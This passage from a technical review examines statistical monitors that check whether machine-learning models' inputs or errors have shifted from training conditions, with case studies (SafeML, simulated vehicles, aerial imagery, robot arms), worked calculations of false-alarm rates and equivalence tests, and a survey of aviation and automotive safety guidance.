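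The mathematical argument starts from a classifier that separates two classes with a threshold and makes fewer mistakes the further apart the classes are. SafeML then replaces the two classes with the training and live data and reverses the relation, so that a larger distance means more mistakes. This is plausible, but it does not follow from the two-class case, and Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge that some models tolerate some shift. The relation therefore needs experimental support.

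The first experiments used artificial datasets with two features and two classes. In one, called XOR, each class occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate the classes. The table compares accuracy estimates from three distances with the lowest accuracy in ten rounds of cross-validation.

| Classifier | Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate | Anderson–Darling estimate | Wasserstein estimate | Lowest true accuracy |
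|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | 77.2% | 90.3% | 75.5% | 50.8% |
| Decision tree | 92.8% | 98.8% | 92.5% | 98.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.1% | 99.3% | 95.9% | 97.5% |
| Support vector machine | 93.1% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| Random forest | 93.0% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 99.6% |

The Wasserstein distance is the area between two distribution functions. All three distances rank the linear classifier last, but they overestimate its accuracy by 25 to 39 percentage points. Their estimates are least reliable for this classifier, which is the only one a safety monitor would need to stop.

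The data in this experiment did not shift. The distance was larger for the linear classifier because it assigned many points to the wrong class, which distorted the groups. A second experiment, on simulated network traffic with cyberattacks, also split its data at random. Both experiments measured the model's error, but neither set an alarm threshold or measured false alarms.

Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist, in *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, applied the same method to photographs taken from cars. They cut out the labelled objects, trained a network to recognise 23 classes and compared each class's accuracy with its distance from the training data. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 98% and was lowest for barriers, which also had the largest distance. Bergler and colleagues attribute this to the many kinds of barrier in the class.

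They conclude that a vehicle could use SafeML to detect drift early, but their test images were a random half of the dataset's validation set, so the experiment includes no change over time. It shows that distance can help identify a class that is hard to recognise, but it includes no alarm threshold.

Farhad and colleagues measured how far correct and incorrect predictions were from the training data. In their driving simulator, the points that a nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong had an average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.083, compared with 0.019 for the points it got right. For traffic signs, they left one class out of training, and the distances completely separated correct from incorrect predictions. Most of the incorrect predictions were for images from the missing class.

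A monitor in service can't sort its inputs this way, because it does not know which answers are wrong. If 20% of the answers in a simulator window are wrong, the distance of the whole window is at most

0.8 × 0.019 + 0.2 × 0.083 = 0.032

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level needs about 1,800 readings to detect a gap of 0.032, but the study's buffer held 120. A distance that clearly separates right from wrong answers may therefore be little use for detecting a moderate loss of accuracy.

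### Later versions of SafeML

*StaDRe and StaDRo* (2022) extends SafeML to time series forecasting, which is closer to most sensor monitoring than image recognition is. It uses the same statistical distances to estimate a forecasting model's reliability and robustness.

Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, changed what happens after an alarm by sending it to a Bayesian network, a model that combines uncertain evidence about speed, distance and sensor quality. Their example is a simulated convoy of vehicles that reads speed-limit signs. For each image, the monitor compares the red, green and blue pixel values with those in training images of the predicted sign. It raises an alarm that the image is unfamiliar if any of the three p-values is 0.01 or less. In one case with a vehicle below the speed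 limit, an alarm raised the network's estimated probability of a critical machine-learning failure from 4% to 54%.

This makes the test one piece of evidence among several, which suits its uncertainty better than a simple pass or fail. The test itself has weaker support. Arshadizadeh and colleagues concentrated on images that the network had misclassified, and they cite as evidence one dark image whose pixel values had a narrower range than those of the training images. Almost any single photograph has a narrower range than thousands combined, so ordinary images might fail too. The monitor flagged eight of the ten examples in one table, including two that the network had classified correctly. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for a large set of ordinary images.

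Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Q-SafeML*, list other extensions of SafeML, including one that examines layers inside the network, and mention that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification for uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML. They also built a version of SafeML for quantum computers. Across four datasets, its best distance had a correlation of 0.54 with accuracy, which is not significant at the 5% level because a correlation across only four datasets has to exceed 0.95.

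### Aerial photographs and the length of the window

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, studied a naturally occurring distribution shift. They trained three networks to classify aerial photographs from one dataset, then tested them on photographs of the same kinds of scene from two others, which different teams had collected in different places. Accuracy fell by 4.6 to 9.3 percentage points on one of the new datasets and by 7.4 to 13.8 on the other. On each, the most robust network lost about half as much accuracy as the least robust one.

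They then ran detectors from two open-source libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on the values just before each network's final layer, using windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Longer windows generally gave higher detection rates. In the setting that the paper presents in most detail, Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test detected nearly all shifted windows even with 16 images. NannyML's Hellinger distance, which compares histograms, detected few at that length and improved as the window grew. The ranking also changed with the network and the dataset, so a plant could not simply adopt the detector that ranked first.

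The detection rate is measured only on shifted windows, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 100%. Comparing detectors also requires their false alarm rates on unchanged windows, which the main results do not include. In Singh's experiment, for example, the population stability index raised an alarm on every unchanged batch of 50 records.

Methods that score one image at a time don't have to wait for a full window, but they did worse. Their area under the ROC curve was between 0.71 and 0.77, and their false-positive rate was 83% to 88% at a true-positive rate of 95%. They took between 0.1 and 4 milliseconds per image. The paper's timings exclude the time needed to fill a window. At the longest setting, that would be 64 seconds for a drone that takes one photograph a second.

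Almansour and Tonguz point out that switching datasets changes many things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the loss of accuracy. The switch is also abrupt, more like moving a drone to another country than the slow ageing of its camera.

### Rain and sensor noise in simulated vehicles

Two older experiments measured how quickly a monitor reacts to a shift, which requires knowing when the shift began. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos tested the 2020 version of their conformal monitor in a driving simulator. A network used camera images to estimate the distance to a stopped car, and a controller used the estimate to brake. The training images contained only light rain. In the test, the rain grew heavier over several seconds, making this one of the few experiments with a gradual shift.

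The monitor computed conformal p-values against a fixed set of 2,040 calibration images. One version used a second network to generate slight variations of the current image, which gave the monitor several p-values for each moment. The other used a sliding window of recent images. Successive images are correlated, but Cai and Koutsoukos assume that over a short window the differences between them are mostly random noise.

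In 92 of 200 simulated drives, the rain went beyond the range in the training data, and both versions detected all 92. With the best settings, the sliding-window version took 13 frames, or about two thirds of a second, to detect the shift, and it raised no false alarms in the other 108 drives. However, these settings were chosen for a short delay, and the paper describes no separate set of drives for checking them. If each drive lasted about seven seconds, as the paper's example did, the 108 drives add up to only 13 minutes. No false alarms in 13 minutes is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 an hour.

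In one of the paper's drives in heavy rain, the network's distance estimate was off by almost 11 metres, compared with an average of 0.56 metres in ordinary testing, and the car hit the one in front. A second experiment used lines painted on the road to mislead a self-driving car. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 drives, although the car crashed in only 69.

In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied an aircraft that uses camera images to follow a runway's centre line as it taxis in a flight simulator. They trained a small network to tell older images from newer ones. If nothing has changed, half the network's answers should be right. The monitor bets on right answers, multiplying its capital by 1.46 after each one and by 0.54 after each wrong one. The alarm threshold of 100 corresponds to a significance level of 1%, provided that the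 order of unchanged data carries no information.

Hindy and colleagues added random noise to the images to imitate a degraded sensor. Their monitor raised an alarm after 14.92 steps on average, while an older conformal method took 38.10. For images from an unfamiliar airport, the averages were 21.73 and 62.80. Neither method raised a false alarm in 100 trials without a shift.

The betting rule explains most of the first figure. Even if the network is always right, the capital takes 13 steps to reach 100, since 1.46¹² is still slightly below it. With one wrong answer, it takes 15. The network must therefore have recognised the noisy images almost every time. Images from a sensor that had only begun to degrade would be much harder to recognise, and the experiment does not show how much longer the alarm would then take.

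Hindy and colleagues found that the mean squared error of the model's position estimates rose from 0.17 to 0.885 with the noise and to 0.771 at the new airport. They also ran a second monitor on the model's outputs to help identify the cause. Noise usually triggers the image monitor first, while a new airport usually triggers the output monitor first. Replacing the sensor when the image monitor triggered first brought the error back to 0.175, while retraining the model without regard to the cause left it at 0.549. In the simulator, replacing a sensor means removing the added noise, so a real repair may be less successful. A test on a small floating robot with a real camera gave similar results (23.45 steps against 31.9), but the noise was again artificial.

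### From these experiments to sensors in service

The table sets out what each study used and measured.

| Study | Data | Shift | Control of false alarms | Model error measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and Chan | Recorded gas-sensor measurements | Natural, over ten batches | 5% over the whole run | No |
| Marinova and colleagues | Photographs | Injected, abrupt | 5% per batch | Yes |
| Almansour and Tonguz | Aerial photographs | Natural, change of dataset | No rate for unchanged windows in the main results | Yes |
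| Aslansefat and colleagues | Artificial data and simulated network traffic | None, random split | None | Yes |
| Bergler and colleagues | Photographs from cars | None, random split | None | Yes |
| Farhad and colleagues | Driving simulator and traffic signs | Simulated driving styles and an omitted class | Threshold from the model's errors | Yes |
| Arshadizadeh and colleagues | Traffic signs | None added, misclassified images | 1% per colour channel | Only for selected images |
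| Cai and Koutsoukos | Driving simulator | Injected, gradual rain and painted lines | Tuned threshold | In example drives |
| Hindy and colleagues | Flight simulator and a laboratory robot | Injected noise and new surroundings | 1% over the whole run | Yes, in the simulator |

None of these studies follows both an ageing sensor and the error of a model that depends on it. Only the gas-sensor data come from sensors that changed over a long period of use, and that analysis has no model whose error could be compared with the alarms. The studies that measure error use artificial shifts, a change of dataset or no shift.

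An experimenter who injects a shift knows when it began, can measure the detection delay and can repeat the experiment with a weaker shift. Adding drift to real recordings, as in the clean-room study described earlier, also keeps the background noise and daily cycles realistic. But the experimenter still chooses the form of the drift, and one that is easy to generate, such as uniform noise on every image, may be simpler than real drift. An old sensor may lose sensitivity, develop an offset and respond more slowly, all at different rates and partly depending on the weather.

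Natural drift is realistic, but nobody knows exactly when it started, so an early alarm could be either a prompt detection or a false alarm. Few recordings are long enough to tell which it was. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor raises at most one false alarm per 1,000 hours, an engineer needs about 3,000 hours of unchanged data with no false alarms. Collecting that much data takes four months, and the sensor itself may begin to drift in that time.

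A more accurate instrument beside the sensor, like the one at Cape Point, would help with both problems. It would show roughly when the sensor began to drift, and it would provide correct values for calculating the model's error in the same windows that the monitor tests.

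## Whether a passed test justifies trusting the model's output

Few plants have a more accurate instrument beside every sensor, so engineers usually have to judge a model's accuracy from the readings alone. The argument for doing this with a precondition check starts with the accuracy that developers measured on held-out data from the training distribution. If the test on the live window shows no departure from that distribution, then by this argument the measured accuracy still holds and other systems can use the output.

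If the live distribution is close to the training distribution, the network's error rates under the two are also close. The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A wrong answer from the network is one such event, so its error rate can differ by at most d between training and live conditions. If P(y | x) has not changed, d equals the distance between the two input distributions. A network with a 2% error rate in training conditions would then have an error rate of at most 5% on live inputs whose distribution is within 0.03 of the training distribution.

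The usual tests do not show that d is small, because they compare single readings while the network's input is a whole window. Suppose the pump's readings are independent and normal, and their mean shifts by 0.01 standard deviations. The gap between the distributions of single readings is 0.004, below the Kolmogorov–Smirnov critical value of 0.0066 for a window of 42,000 readings. But the window's average shifts by 0.01 × √42,000, or about two of its own standard deviations, and the distance between the distributions of whole windows is 0.69. The theorem then allows the error rate to rise by up to 69 percentage points. A well-behaved network would hardly react to such a small offset, but an engineer has to check the network itself to establish that.

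The measured accuracy is also an average. If a network is right on 99.9% of healthy windows and 80% of damaged ones, and 5% of the windows come from damaged bearings, the overall accuracy is 98.9%. The network can match that figure in service and still misclassify a fifth of the damaged windows, which matter most.

### What a pass implies about the window

A pass means only that the test found little evidence of change. The probability that a passed window has shifted depends on the test's power and on how common shifts are. Suppose 1% of windows have shifted, the power is 80% and α is 5%. On average, 10,000 windows then divide as follows.

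| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Unchanged | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or 14%, are real. Of the 9,425 windows that pass, 20 have shifted, or about 0.2%. That looks reassuring, but 99% of the windows had not shifted in the first place. The test's own contribution is the factor by which a pass changes the odds of a shift:

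odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − power)/(1 − α)

Here a pass multiplies the odds of a shift by 0.2/0.95, or 0.21. If half the windows had shifted, as might happen with an old sensor, 17% of the windows that passed would be shifted. When readings stay normal and only their mean changes, a normality test's power is only α, so the factor is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds of such a shift.

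Repeated passes are evidence only against shifts that the test can detect. Suppose a sensor has a 1% chance of having shifted permanently. Half of this risk comes from shifts that the test detects 80% of the time, and half from shifts it cannot detect. A few independent passes nearly rule out the detectable shifts, but the probability of a shift never falls below about 0.5%.

Lowering α mostly helps the person who handles the alarms. With α at 0.1% and windows long enough to keep the power at 80%, 89% of alarms are real, but shifted windows still make up 0.2% of those that pass.

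Withholding outputs when the test fails may reduce the model's error rate only slightly. Suppose the network is wrong on 2% of unchanged windows and 50% of shifted ones. Without a check, its overall error rate is 2.5%. With α at 5%, the check lowers the error rate to 2.1% among passed windows but withholds nearly 6% of all outputs. If shifts are rare, most of the remaining errors occur on unchanged windows, and no test for a shift can remove them.

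### Equivalence testing

Equivalence testing reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that the live and training distributions are similar. Its null hypothesis is that they differ by at least a stated margin, and a window passes only if the test rejects this hypothesis. Drug regulators use the same approach to decide whether a generic medicine is close enough to the original.

For a mean with known standard deviation σ and a margin Δ, the engineer runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One has to reject a mean at or above μ₀ + Δ, and the other a mean at or below μ₀ − Δ. The window passes both if

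|x̄ − μ₀| < Δ − 1.645σ/√n

The table shows the percentage of windows that pass under this rule and under the ordinary test for a change of mean, with α at 5% and a margin of half a standard deviation.

| Readings | Ordinary test, unchanged | Ordinary test, shifted by the margin | Equivalence test, unchanged | Equivalence test, shifted by the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
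| 20 | 95 | 39 | 45 | 5 |
| 44 | 95 | 9 | 91 | 5 |
| 100 | 95 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 5 |

With too few readings, the ordinary test passes nearly everything, while the equivalence test passes nothing. A designer who uses the equivalence test on a short window therefore loses outputs instead of letting shifted windows through. The equivalence test needs more data when the margin is small. For a margin of a tenth of a standard deviation, it needs about 1,080 independent readings to pass 90% of unchanged windows.

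The equivalence test extends to whole distributions. In a window of n independent readings, the observed Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance D falls more than 1.358/√n below the true gap at most 5% of the time. A window can therefore pass when D is below δ − 1.358/√n, where δ is the smallest gap the designer refuses to accept. The tolerance rule raises an alarm only when D is above δ + 1.358/√n. With δ at 0.02 and 42,000 independent readings, the two limits are 0.013 and 0.027, so a window with a distance of 0.02 passes under the tolerance rule but fails the equivalence test.

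Equivalence testing repairs the weakest step of the argument, but it still needs a margin, and a margin on the inputs has no fixed relation to the model's errors. The designer can instead set the margin on the error rate and test it with labelled data. The performance test that Dolin and colleagues propose takes an acceptable loss of performance as its null hypothesis, so a pass means only that there was too little evidence of an unacceptable loss. An engineer who tolerates an error rate below 5% would instead need to take a rate of 5% or more as the null hypothesis and reject it. At the 5% significance level, this takes 59 correct answers in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A network with a true error rate of 2% would get 59 in a row right only 30% of the time, so the engineer would need more answers and a rule that allows a few mistakes.

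### Preliminary tests in statistics

Statisticians have long studied a similar use of normality tests, checking whether data meet the normality assumption of Student's t-test before running it. *To test or not to test* (Rochon, Gondan and Kieser, 2012) describes a common two-stage procedure in which researchers run a Shapiro–Wilk test first, then use the t-test if the data pass and the Mann–Whitney test if they fail.

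The main difficulty is that the samples that pass are not typical of the population they came from. According to *A frequentist two-sample test based on Bayesian model selection* (2011), a preliminary F-test for equal variances raises the false-alarm rate of the combined procedure and reduces its power. For example, if 10 readings come from a distribution with variance 4 and 40 come from one with the same mean and variance 1, a t-test that assumes equal variances, run at the 5% level, rejects equal means in about 18% of samples. The F-test misses the difference in variance about a fifth of the time, mostly when the smaller group happens to vary less than usual. The t-test then underestimates the uncertainty even more, and its false-alarm rate among the samples that pass is above 20%.

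Looking only at windows that pass the test can make sensor drift seem smaller than it is. Suppose a thermometer's mean has risen by half a standard deviation and the monitor tests windows of 42 readings at the 5% level. About 10% of the windows pass, and the average measured rise in those windows is only 0.23 standard deviations. An engineer who estimates the drift from passed windows alone would get less than half the true value.

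*Against normality testing* (2023) makes a more basic objection. Non-normal data harm a t-test more the further they are from normal, and less as the sample grows, but the p-value of a normality test falls in both cases. Large samples therefore fail the preliminary test when the t-test would have worked well, while small samples pass when it may not. The paper's simulations suggest that preliminary testing is not necessarily harmful but is not a valid decision rule. Midway and White, who simulated error rates after a failed Shapiro–Wilk test on pooled data, also call the practice incorrect but very common, and add in their study's title that such mistakes "may not matter".

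The objection is stronger for a neural network. A t-test becomes more robust with more data, so a designer can sometimes avoid the problem by collecting a larger sample. But the harm a shift does to a trained network depends on the shift and the network, and a longer monitoring window lowers the p-value without reducing that harm.

### Measuring the error with few labels

Even a perfect test for changes in the inputs would miss concept shift and raise alarms on harmless shifts. In a customer-churn example from Leest and colleagues, the size of a shift in the data was a poor guide to which fault deserved attention. A database join failed for a substantial share of customers in one week, but fixing it would hardly have improved the predictions, which were affected more by a changed payment code.

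The direct remedy is to monitor the error itself. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of correct answers this takes by letting a second model label the rest of the data. Suppose the pump's network disagrees with the second model on 8% of 1,000 unlabelled windows. Technicians then inspect the bearing for another 20 windows. The network was wrong on two of these (10%), but disagreed with the second model on only one (5%). The second model therefore seems to hide about five percentage points of error, and the corrected estimate is

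8% + (10% − 5%) = 13%

On average, the correction removes the second model's bias, however poor that model is, because the same bias appears in both samples. A poor second model only makes the estimate noisier. The method can also give that model less weight, based on how closely the two measures of error agreed in earlier data.

The monitor then computes a lower bound, valid at every step, on the average error since deployment, and an upper bound on the error under nominal conditions. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance.

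Zhang and colleagues tested the method on photographs with gradually increasing noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The true average error crossed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a method that used only the labelled images. A method without any labels raised no alarm during the experiment. On questions for a language model, the average error crossed the limit at step 280, their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method that used only labelled data did so at about step 530. With adaptive weighting, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with the strongest.

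These delays are long for a machine. Each step needs one label, so the alarm in the image experiment took 760 labels. Collecting that many for the pump would mean opening its housing 760 times, which is impractical. The default setting also allowed a 25% probability of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

The average error rate since deployment also rises slowly when performance worsens after a long good period. Suppose the error rate rises by 30 percentage points after 10,000 normal steps and the tolerance is 5 points. The average takes another 2,000 steps to cross the limit, even if the monitor measures every error exactly. The method is therefore better suited to deciding when to replace or retrain a model than to approving the output for one window.

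### Reproducing a shift on labelled data

If labels for the live data arrive too late, an engineer can apply the observed change to old data that already have labels. Leest and colleagues do this in four steps. The system first records what has gone wrong in the data pipeline, such as the fraction of rows for which a join failed. The method then removes the same fields from the old data at the same rate and fills them in as the live software does. Next, it gives more weight to old rows that resemble the current customers, comparing only variables that the fault did not affect. Finally, it runs the model on the altered data and counts the mistakes.

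The evaluation used public datasets whose populations really differed, with artificial faults added. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of the estimated F1 score when the fault was missing data.

| Data | Assume no change | Assume only the population changed | Assume only the recording changed | Reproduce both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmark datasets | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
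| Customer churn | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Loan default | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Reproducing both changes gave the best estimates in most of the comparisons, though not for the F1 score on loan defaults. The error of 6.8 points on customer churn is also large for deciding whether a model is still good enough. In week 8 of the twelve-week churn example, the churn rate nearly doubled and the model's performance fell sharply. The method missed this fall because none of the reweighted variables captured its cause.

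The idea also applies to sensors, although Leest and colleagues used only tabular data. If a calibration shows that the pump's accelerometer has lost half its sensitivity, an engineer can halve the amplitude of the stored, labelled recordings and run the network on them. This would show whether the loss of sensitivity reduces the network's accuracy, which a p-value cannot show. Halving the amplitude also halves the amplifier's noise, so the engineer would have to add the missing noise back. The approach works only for a change whose cause someone has identified.

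### Monitors for stated assumptions

Designers often leave the assumptions behind a precondition check unstated, but some state them and monitor each one. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, start from a mathematical proof that a system with a neural-network controller is safe under certain assumptions, for example about its sensor noise. For each assumption, a monitor estimates the probability that it holds, and a function combines these probabilities into one level of confidence in the proof.

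Suppose the proof needs two assumptions, and the monitors estimate their probabilities as 0.9 and 0.8. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.72. A simple average would give 0.85, which is too high. Ruchkin and colleagues treat such overestimates as worse than underestimates because they can cause missed alarms, which are more dangerous than false ones. They prove bounds on the error of both the product and a weighted average. In tests on a simulated car and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors predicted safety better than the individual ones.

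The probabilities have to be calibrated, so that assumptions with a confidence of 0.9 hold 90% of the time. A p-value is not calibrated in this sense. In the earlier example with 10,000 windows, the right confidence after a pass was 99.8%, and calculating it required the test's power and the frequency of shifts. Ruchkin and colleagues also require that a broken assumption make failure likely. Without this condition, a monitor could assess every assumption correctly and still provide little information about safety.

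Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor one assumption about how a system moves. A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, a system that starts where B is 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of ever leaving the safe region, by the same reasoning as for the gambler's capital in an e-process. When a network has learned B from data, the third condition may fail after deployment.

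The monitor bets that B will increase. When B changes by b, the monitor's capital is multiplied by 1 + λb, where λ is the size of the bet. For example, with λ = 4, a rise of 0.05 multiplies the capital by 1.2. The monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches 1/α. It chooses λ from recent changes in B and keeps it at or below 1/B so that the capital can't become negative. In simulations with valid certificates and α at 5%, no starting point produced false alarms in more than 0.9% of its runs.

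Alarms did not always coincide with unsafe behavior. In one simulated system, a disturbance invalidated the certificate and 47% of runs raised an alarm, but no runs left the safe region. In another, 43% of runs left the safe region, and stopping runs at the alarm reduced this to 23%.

Cao and colleagues also tested a robot arm under a learned controller, in 180 runs with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints. The team then corrected the controller's outputs using data from the runs.

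| | No response to the alarm | Stop at the alarm | Corrected controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm left its workspace | 46% | 11% | 0.6% |
| Arm completed its task | 7% | 6% | 56% |

Some runs left the workspace in only 35 to 39 steps, too few for the monitor to gather enough evidence. Cao and colleagues had already lowered the alarm threshold at the start of each run so that the monitor would react faster. This reduced the share of runs that left the workspace from 22% to 11%, but raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run.

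In the Bayesian safety model of Arshadizadeh and colleagues, a distribution test similarly serves as evidence about one assumption. The model outputs a probability for each of six system states, from normal driving to an unreliable classifier, and each state has its own response. Arshadizadeh and colleagues accept false alarms on correctly read signs because they consider the switch to a simpler cruise control non-disruptive. But testing three colour channels at the 1% level could trigger that switch for up to one ordinary sign in 34, which drivers might well find disruptive.

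### Systems in use and official guidance

Published examples of deployed systems that use a normality test to decide whether to accept a learned model's output are hard to find. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes a similar NASA prototype that uses different checks. Its network guides a taxiing aircraft from camera images and was tested in a flight simulator. A separate monitor, written as conventional software, determines whether the aircraft should use the network's output, switch to a second network or hand control to a simpler fallback.

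Most of the monitor's rules concern conditions that an engineer can name. The image must not be too dark or too blurred, the aircraft must be in a part of the runway that the training data cover, and the network's output must not change abruptly. Another rule limits operation to between 9:00 and 14:30, because all the training images came from 9:00 and the aircraft's afternoon shadow on the runway confused the network. A test on image brightness might have missed this shift.

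The monitor ignores short violations because reacting to each would cause too many false alarms. It also limits how often the system can switch between components. The second network performs worse overall but better when certain parts of the lens are dirty, so the monitor switches to it then.

The design follows ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft with functions that developers cannot fully verify. Under the standard, the monitor and the fallback need their own assurance, and trusted inputs are not enough to make the learned component trusted. This is stricter than the argument at the start of this section, where a pass on the inputs was enough to trust the model's output.

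European aviation guidance sets objectives and leaves the method to the developer. He and Schumann list the relevant objectives from the 2021 guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA): developers should record the input space and operating parameters behind their choice of training data, give measurable guarantees of how well the model generalises, and decide whether the remaining risk calls for further safeguards. None of the listed objectives prescribes a statistical test. A joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean has sections on out-of-distribution detection and runtime monitoring, and EASA's later guidance has a section on the operational design domain, the range of conditions a system is designed for.

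EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules. According to its terms of reference, the work builds on the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The agency published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes it as guidance on meeting the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems, with a second proposal planned for 2026. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework offers only limited help in defining the operating domain and tracing it through to the neural network. If the operating domain is poorly defined, the reference sample used in a precondition check may not cover the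 conditions it should.

For road vehicles, the main international documents are ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any component failing, and ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of AI. In Germany, DIN SPEC 92005 cites SafeML, but the citation does not make the method mandatory. Medical guidance focuses more on performance than on inputs. Dolin and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration emphasises statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance, although only 9% of the AI healthcare tools on its register had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

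### What to do when the check fails

Whether a failed check justifies withholding the output depends on how often a simpler fallback would be wrong. In the example with 10,000 windows, 14% of the failed windows had really shifted. With error rates of 50% on shifted windows and 2% on unchanged ones, the network is wrong on about 8.7% of the failed windows. If the fallback is wrong 5% of the time, the plant should switch to it. If the fallback is wrong 15% of the time, the system should still pass on the network's output, with a warning.

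An automatic fallback is the only response fast enough for a vehicle or a robot arm, and it needs no diagnosis. The protective stop kept most of the faulty robot arms inside their workspace, but few completed their tasks. Stopping is also not always safe, for example for an aircraft in flight. The designer therefore has to check that the fallback works under the conditions that trigger it. A backup that reads the same faulty sensor may fail along with the network.

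Human review suits slow decisions, such as when to replace a bearing. Technicians can use information the test lacks, including maintenance records and the sound of the machine. But at one window a second, the example produces about 207 alarms an hour. A plant that relies on technicians therefore needs a much lower α, or a rule that groups successive alarms into one case.

A system can keep an output available after a failed test by widening its stated uncertainty. For example, it could attach an error rate of 2.1% to outputs that pass and 8.7% to those that fail, and let the next system decide how to use them. This avoids an abrupt change when a p-value moves from 0.051 to 0.049. However, the 8.7% depends on an assumed error rate of 50% after a shift, and the true rate for a new kind of shift is unknown. If the cause is known, reproducing the shift on labelled data can replace the assumption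 with an estimate.

Retraining can restore accuracy after a lasting change in the machine or its surroundings, but it takes time and needs correct answers for data from the new conditions. It is the wrong response to a broken sensor. In the runway experiment by Hindy and colleagues, removing the sensor fault reduced the error far more than retraining without regard to the cause. But restoring the old conditions does not always help. In the last week of the churn example, refreshing an outdated table would have lowered the model's F1 score. After retraining, an engineer has to collect a new reference sample, set new alarm limits and measure the accuracy again, because the old figures describe a model no longer in use.
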